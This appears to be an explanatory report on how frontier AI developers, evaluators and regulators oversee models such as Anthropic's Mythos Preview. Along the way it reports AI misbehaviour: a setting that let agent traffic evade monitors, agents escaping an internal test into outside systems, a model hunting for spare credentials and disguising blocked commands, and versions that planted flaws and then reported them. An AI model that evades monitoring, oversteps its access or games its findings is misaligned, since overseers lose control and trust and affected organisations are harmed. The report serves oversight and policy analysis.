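In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and says they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

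The six members of the METR team have desks and equipment at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why it helps for evaluators to work inside the developer. During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, METR's staff member found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitors were much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside evaluator who could only send questions to the model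 would have had little chance of finding it.

Outside reviewers can have limited access even when they work inside a company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

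Charnock and colleagues propose a permanent arrangement in which evaluators examine how a company monitors its internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would then state which recommendations it planned to follow. Serious disputes would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, the evaluators would turn to the government.

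The companies' main worries are leaks and bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workrooms, company-managed computers and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They acknowledge that a voluntary system may expose a cooperative company to embarrassment or legal trouble while protecting one that refuses to take part. They also mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would encourage companies to join, but they would also let a developer withdraw without the public knowing, the same problem that weakened METR's four-company study.

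An outside investigation can help before the investigators have read anything. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was collecting records for METR.

Even under the full proposal, evaluators could not stop a deployment themselves. A bank supervisor's warning matters because the regulator has legal powers, whereas METR would have to persuade the company's leaders or board, or publish its findings and hope that others put pressure on them.

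### When Anthropic has to publish

Outsiders depend on what the company publishes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied when staff began using Mythos Preview, requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Such internal models include, at a minimum, those that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

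Between reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how a new model changes the analysis in either of two situations:

- it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report;
- it determines that an internal model meets the test above, in which case it has 30 days.

Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April. By then its staff had been using the model for six weeks, and many partners for several weeks. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, examines whether publication came too late.

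The dispute over early customers is about the meaning of "publicly", which the policy does not define. Anthropic appears to have treated the model as publicly deployed by 7 April, when only the launch partners and about 40 other organisations had access. The post's author sees no principled reason to count that as public but not the launch partners' earlier access, and so thinks Anthropic probably broke its policy. On a reading more favourable to Anthropic, a small, unannounced pilot is not public, and the deployment became public when the company announced it and extended it to the other organisations. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better than the author acknowledges, but it would let a developer give a risky model to many customers without publishing anything, as long as it did not announce the release.

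The case about internal use is less clear. On the stricter reading, Mythos Preview met the test because Anthropic rated it riskier than previous models and used it extensively as an autonomous agent. On the more lenient reading, a risk can be higher than before and still be too small to count as "significant", and staff may not have used the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which called the stricter reading more natural, but found its conclusion too strong and left the question open.

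The timing rule has a larger gap, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that a model meets the test, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on the first day of internal use, the discussion would have been due in late March. Publication on 7 April was on time if the company decided after about 8 March, or never decided. The author would prefer Anthropic to decide before internal use begins, which makes sense because a model can sabotage a company's research without reaching a customer.

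The author doubts that the delay matters much for catastrophic risk and is more concerned about whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. By August, the company had changed its rules on the dates that risk reports cover, redactions, and how it reviews the reports. These rules are still promises that the company makes and can amend on its own.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

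The state receives these summaries, but the law keeps them confidential from the public and the developer's customers. The law also does not give the office power to approve internal use in advance. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. A single incident would have to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an agent that wiped one company's database would rarely cause harm near that scale.

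A developer also has a lot of freedom in writing its framework. Mowshowitz reports a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but without binding provisions the state has little to enforce.

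Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance. Developers would have less freedom to decide whether anyone checks their work, although they would still choose and hire the auditor.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

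Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict or block their access to the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

### The planned European investigations

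The summer's break-ins may be the first major test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, which may give the companies a defence. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's case seems to fit this description, because its research model was unreleased and its agents escaped during an internal test.

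The exemption does not, however, cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies' systems. The lawyers could answer that OpenAI had planned a closed test and that an accident did not turn it into a real-world trial. The exemption also suits an unreleased model better than one already on sale. If the Commission accepts the broad reading, its powers will be weakest during internal testing, where the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

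### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States has already overridden a developer's decision to release a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

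At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Unlike METR, the government could keep a model off the market whatever the developer thought of the risk, but its reasoning is harder to examine than METR's. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what would lead it to block another model.

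## How the warning reaches organisations with restricted access

METR and the regulators deal with the developer, but each Glasswing partner had to decide for itself how closely to supervise Mythos Preview. Anthropic's public advice on this consists of two short passages in a system card of about 245 pages.

### Two passages, two pages apart

On page 58, Anthropic urged outside users not to deploy the model anywhere its "reckless actions could lead to hard-to-reverse harms". On page 60, it urged Glasswing users to "remain cautious about deploying Claude Mythos Preview unmonitored" where the model could cause significant harm.

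The advice on page 58 is to keep the model out of certain settings, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Even a partner that watches every action should keep the agent away from a database the partner could not restore. The advice on page 60 covers more kinds of harm, including damage the partner could repair, but it is only to be cautious, and it applies only when nobody is monitoring the agent.

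| Possible harm | Monitored? | Page 58 | Page 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant but reversible | Yes | No advice | No advice |
| Significant but reversible | No | No advice | Be cautious |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Do not deploy | No advice |
| Hard to reverse | No | Do not deploy | Be cautious |

In the last row, someone who has read only page 60 could conclude that a careful partner may run the model unmonitored on systems the partner cannot restore. This mistake is likely because page 60 is part of the card's list of key findings, where a busy reader would look first. Summaries can also blur the difference between pages 58 and 60. The online notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarise the advice as not deploying the model unmonitored where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. This implies that adding a monitor would make the deployment acceptable, which page 58 does not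 allow.

Both passages leave a lot for the user to interpret. Almost any agent with a network connection could leak something, and leaks can't be undone. If "could" on page 58 means any possibility, the advice rules out much of the work that Glasswing was for, so a partner has to decide how likely the harm must be before the advice applies. To follow page 60, a partner has to decide which harm is significant and what counts as monitoring. A company that only reads its logs the next morning could say in good faith that it monitors its agents.

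### What partners must do and what they may ignore

Partners must follow the conditions of access, though they can ignore advice. Anthropic's terms limit the use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, and its general rules for customers also apply.

The agreements that Glasswing partners signed are not public, but the press has reported some of their content. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the agreements included confidentiality protections at the partners' request. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, had asked Anthropic to reconsider them. In May, according to Quartz (2026), the company began telling partners that they could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Whether the agreements also require partners to monitor their agents is unknown.

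Anthropic's published rules require human oversight in some situations. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review medical, legal or financial advice from Claude before it reaches the individual it concerns. If Claude controls equipment that could physically hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must also enforce limits on variables such as speed and temperature. These rules protect individuals, so they would usually not cover an agent that wipes a software company's database.

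Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which covers agents in general, gives examples of prohibited uses, such as phishing, mass surveillance and logging in with another person's stored password. None of them concerns a customer who fails to supervise an agent.

Other terms leave the decision about oversight to the customer. In its business terms for Google Cloud, Anthropic (2024) made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Its *K12 Terms*, for schools, contain the same wording. Its consumer terms make users responsible for every action they have Claude take.

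Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn that preview services "may not be suitable for production use". They limit Anthropic's liability for these services to the lower of $1,000 and the fees the customer paid in the past 12 months. If that clause applied to a Glasswing partner that had used only free credits, the limit could be zero, though the partner's private agreement may set different terms.

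### Would the engineer see it?

The engineer who connects the agent to a partner's systems and sets its permissions most needs the warning, and would probably start with the launch post, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The post refers readers to the system card for the model's safety properties but does not mention the advice on supervision. It presents the model's independence as a strength, reporting that Mythos Preview made nearly all of its vulnerability discoveries "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". Anthropic also planned to develop practical recommendations with security organisations. It listed seven possible topics, including software updates and automated patching, but none was about supervising agents.

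Partners could use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, and engineers using a cloud provider would next read that provider's documentation. *Claude Mythos Preview*, on AWS's European site, repeats Anthropic's description of a model built for "cybersecurity, autonomous coding, and long-running agents". Long unattended runs are among the conditions that make oversight most necessary.

AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, the equivalent page for the next model, explains service tiers, regions and data sharing, and gives sample code that sends the model a greeting. It labels the model a beta service but gives no advice on oversight. It also tells the reader to create a long-term access key, but Anthropic's access programme now requires customers to replace such keys at least every seven days. The two companies do not seem to have coordinated their instructions closely.

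Approval for restricted access comes by email. The software company Fintable posted the one it received on 2 September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). At that time the programme covered less capable models than Mythos. The email's section "A note on ongoing monitoring" says that Anthropic will monitor the customer's use of the model and may withdraw access. The April system card used "monitoring" differently, to mean the partner watching the agent.

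An engineer who relied on these public documents would therefore find the warning only on page 58 of the system card. Anthropic may well have told partners about it directly, since it worked closely with them in the first weeks. That would have been easier with 50 organisations than with the much larger group that has access now.

An engineer who did see the warning could act on most of it by restricting the agent's permissions and network access, keeping logs and requiring approval for risky commands. The system card also describes what to look for, such as searches for spare credentials and attempts to disguise a blocked command. The card is less useful as a set of instructions because it does not recommend particular permissions or report how often the model misbehaves in security work.

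A partner that calls the model through its API also has to build its own checks, because the automatic mode in Claude Code, whose limits Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage, does not apply to programs the partner wrote. An engineer may also lack the authority to follow the advice on page 58. Managers decide whether to keep the model off production systems altogether, and they may have joined Glasswing to protect those systems.

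### A partner scans its own software

Suppose a payments company wants Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the software that handles its live transactions.

The agent can read a copy of the source code in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. It cannot affect a live payment or send the code anywhere else, so neither passage rules out this use. The company should still keep a log, but it doesn't need a person to approve each step.

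To prove that a flaw is real, the agent has to exploit it. If it does this on a test system with invented customers, the worst likely result is a broken test system. On the live system, a failed attempt could corrupt payment records or stop the service, and the advice on page 58 is against trying this even with someone watching. The company also has to prevent the agent from moving from the test system to the live one by itself. If the test system rejects its login, the agent may search for another password, as Mythos Preview did in rare cases. The company should remove the live system's passwords from the machine beforehand, rather than rely on an instruction not to use them.

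Earlier versions sometimes planted flaws and then reported them, so the company should also reproduce each finding on a copy of the code that the agent has never been able to edit.

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that verifying and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them. If the partners had found all of these, they would average about 200 each. At half a day per flaw, one person would need about 100 working days to check them. A company with that backlog would be tempted to let the agent verify and patch the flaws unsupervised.

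The launch post also lists penetration testing, a simulated attack on a company's systems, among the tasks Anthropic expected partners to carry out. Running such a test on a live payment system is a clear example of what page 58 warns against. A partner can avoid this by attacking a replica instead, but the launch post does not suggest doing so.

A later product includes some of these precautions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own code, could use Mythos 5. The tool returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a person must approve every patch before the company can apply it. Anthropic designed the tool this way mainly to prevent misuse, because a user who receives only findings cannot ask the model for an attack. This design also keeps a reckless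 model away from live systems, even if the tool's users have not read the system card.

### What happened to the warning after April

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before receiving access. The announcement suggested further uses for the model, including automated responses to threats, but did not repeat either passage of the warning. An unsupervised agent responding to attacks on a water company could cause significant harm if it shut down the wrong computer.

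On 6 October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, describes them:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Some of the required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login, short-lived keys |
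| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also outbound network controls and background checks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk testing of critical systems | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also managed devices, and a review with the US government |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic says this tier is for systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Reckless actions in these settings could cause hard-to-reverse harm, so the programme now supports work that partners were advised in April to avoid, at least on live systems. The guide prohibits users from deliberately destroying data on a large scale or causing physical damage, but gives no instructions for preventing an agent from doing so by accident.

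Some of the programme's requirements would help with a reckless agent anyway. Outbound network controls could stop it from publishing confidential files or attacking an outside company, but Defense Access, which is open to the widest range of users, does not require them. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand, but this approval need not cover what the agent does during the test. A security firm that uses Claude on a customer's behalf must have its staff review the finished work, but a report on 20 flaws may not show that the agent also deleted a folder.

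Anthropic also assesses applicants by how far it can trust them. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* guide (2026) lists factors including the nature of an organisation's work, its identity, its legal environment and its end customers. The guide does not list whether the organisation can supervise an agent.

This matters more as access widens. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a government identity document can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Someone working alone is much less likely than Google or JPMorganChase to have a colleague who can watch the agent.

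Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the newest model, also directs biologists to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. It explains that access is restricted to prevent cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and refers readers to the system card for safety results. The warning about supervision does not appear on the product page, in the programme guide or in the June announcement. None of the three withdraws the warning either, so a customer cannot tell from them whether it still applies.

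Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's behavioural tests, so the record does not support better behaviour as the reason for dropping the warning, though it would be a good one. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk as low, which was higher than its April rating. In August, it had also said that it was developing guidance for organisations that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so it evidently still saw a need for advice.

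### What Anthropic can see

Retaining data lets Anthropic monitor restricted models itself. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days. For certain models, its service terms let it store and review customers' inputs and outputs even if it had earlier agreed to keep none of their data.

In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the Cyber Verification Program, excluded organisations with a zero data retention agreement. By October, organisations that already had an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models could join the program and keep that exemption. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

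The programme normally requires that people can review automated safety alerts, but Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which AWS offers AI models, does not yet support this. Until it does, or the new storage system is ready, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can join through Bedrock, even though these are the customers whose activity Anthropic can see least.

In principle, Anthropic's records could reveal a reckless agent. The agent's commands and their results pass through the model, so the records might well show that it deleted a database. But Anthropic gives cyber misuse as its reason for keeping the programme's data, and it does not promise in the guide to look for accidents or tell the customer about them. Even if it did, reviewing stored records could not replace the partner's own live checks.

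### OpenAI's programme and Google's role

OpenAI also offers security specialists models with fewer restrictions. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI then added more levels of verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive with security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, compared with about 40 organisations for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since added tiers and a route for individuals, which makes its programme more like OpenAI's.

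The safeguards that PYMNTS lists are preventing misuse while making the tools widely available, releasing systems carefully and updating them, and supporting defenders. These mainly concern who gets the model and what they intend to do with it, and they include no guidance for security teams on supervising an agent. OpenAI has instead built some help with supervision into products, such as the confirmation requests in its former Operator agent. Such checks work even if the user has never read a warning, but a company that builds its own agent on the model has to add them.

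Google is a Glasswing partner and also sells Anthropic's models. Customers in Anthropic's programme who use Google's Agent Platform must accept an "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. The data sharing, like Anthropic's own retention rules, helps Anthropic detect misuse by customers.

Vetting users can also prevent some accidents. Verma and Tkeshelashvili pointed out that unauthorised users might get hold of Mythos and lose control of it, intentionally or not. Such users would have no agreement with Anthropic and might never have heard its advice. But vetting does little to stop a trustworthy user from giving an agent too much freedom, which is the ordinary case.

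### Warning or advertisement?

When a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors how good the model is. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the criticism that Anthropic's warnings served as promotion. It compares the case with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 over concerns about misuse. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and the feared harm did not follow.

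Anthropic may also have limited access because it was short of computing power, a problem that ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* mentions. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 now starts at about a third of those prices. The drop is consistent with the shortage having eased, but it could also reflect a cheaper model or stronger competition.

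In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi distinguishes Mythos Preview from GPT-2, which OpenAI delayed as a general precaution because it did not know what effects the model would have. Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, since it would have given attackers a large supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The evidence supports him, as Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. The warning about hacking was therefore justified, although it was probably also good publicity.

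The criticism applies less well to the advice on supervision, because Anthropic has little to gain from telling customers that its agent might delete their files. A company interested only in promotion would have left the warning out or put it where few people would read it. Anthropic published it, along with embarrassing details of what the model had done, but gave it far less prominence than the model's ability to find flaws.

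### Who should bear the risk

A warning can protect users, but the developer can also use it later to say that it told them about the risk. Whether that defence is fair depends partly on who was better able to prevent the harm.

The payments company knows which of its databases have backups and how long its customers could manage without the service. Anthropic cannot judge this from outside, so it makes sense to leave some decisions to the partner. But Anthropic knows far more about the model, including how it went wrong in internal use. Its April risk update gave partners no estimate of the risk to their own systems. In June, Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help partners find vulnerabilities, but did not mention any for monitoring the agent.

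Rules on misuse should arguably be stricter than rules on supervision. Someone who uses an agent for hacking harms other people, so self-interest does not prevent it, whereas a reckless agent usually harms the organisation that runs it, which already has a reason to be careful. This argument is weaker for Glasswing partners than for most companies, because so many people depend on their software. If an agent's faulty patch took a hospital's systems offline, it would harm patients who had no say in how the supplier used AI.

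If Anthropic's published terms apply, they also give the company little financial reason to make the warning clearer, because the customer decides where human review is needed and bears almost all of the loss when that decision is wrong.

Anthropic could adapt its own rule for physical equipment to require a named person who can stop the agent at any time, technical limits on the agent's permissions that the model cannot change, and a successful test of the backups before the agent may alter live data. Large partners probably do much of this already. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project may have nobody else to monitor the agent, so a product like Claude Security, which has a built-in approval step, would suit them better.
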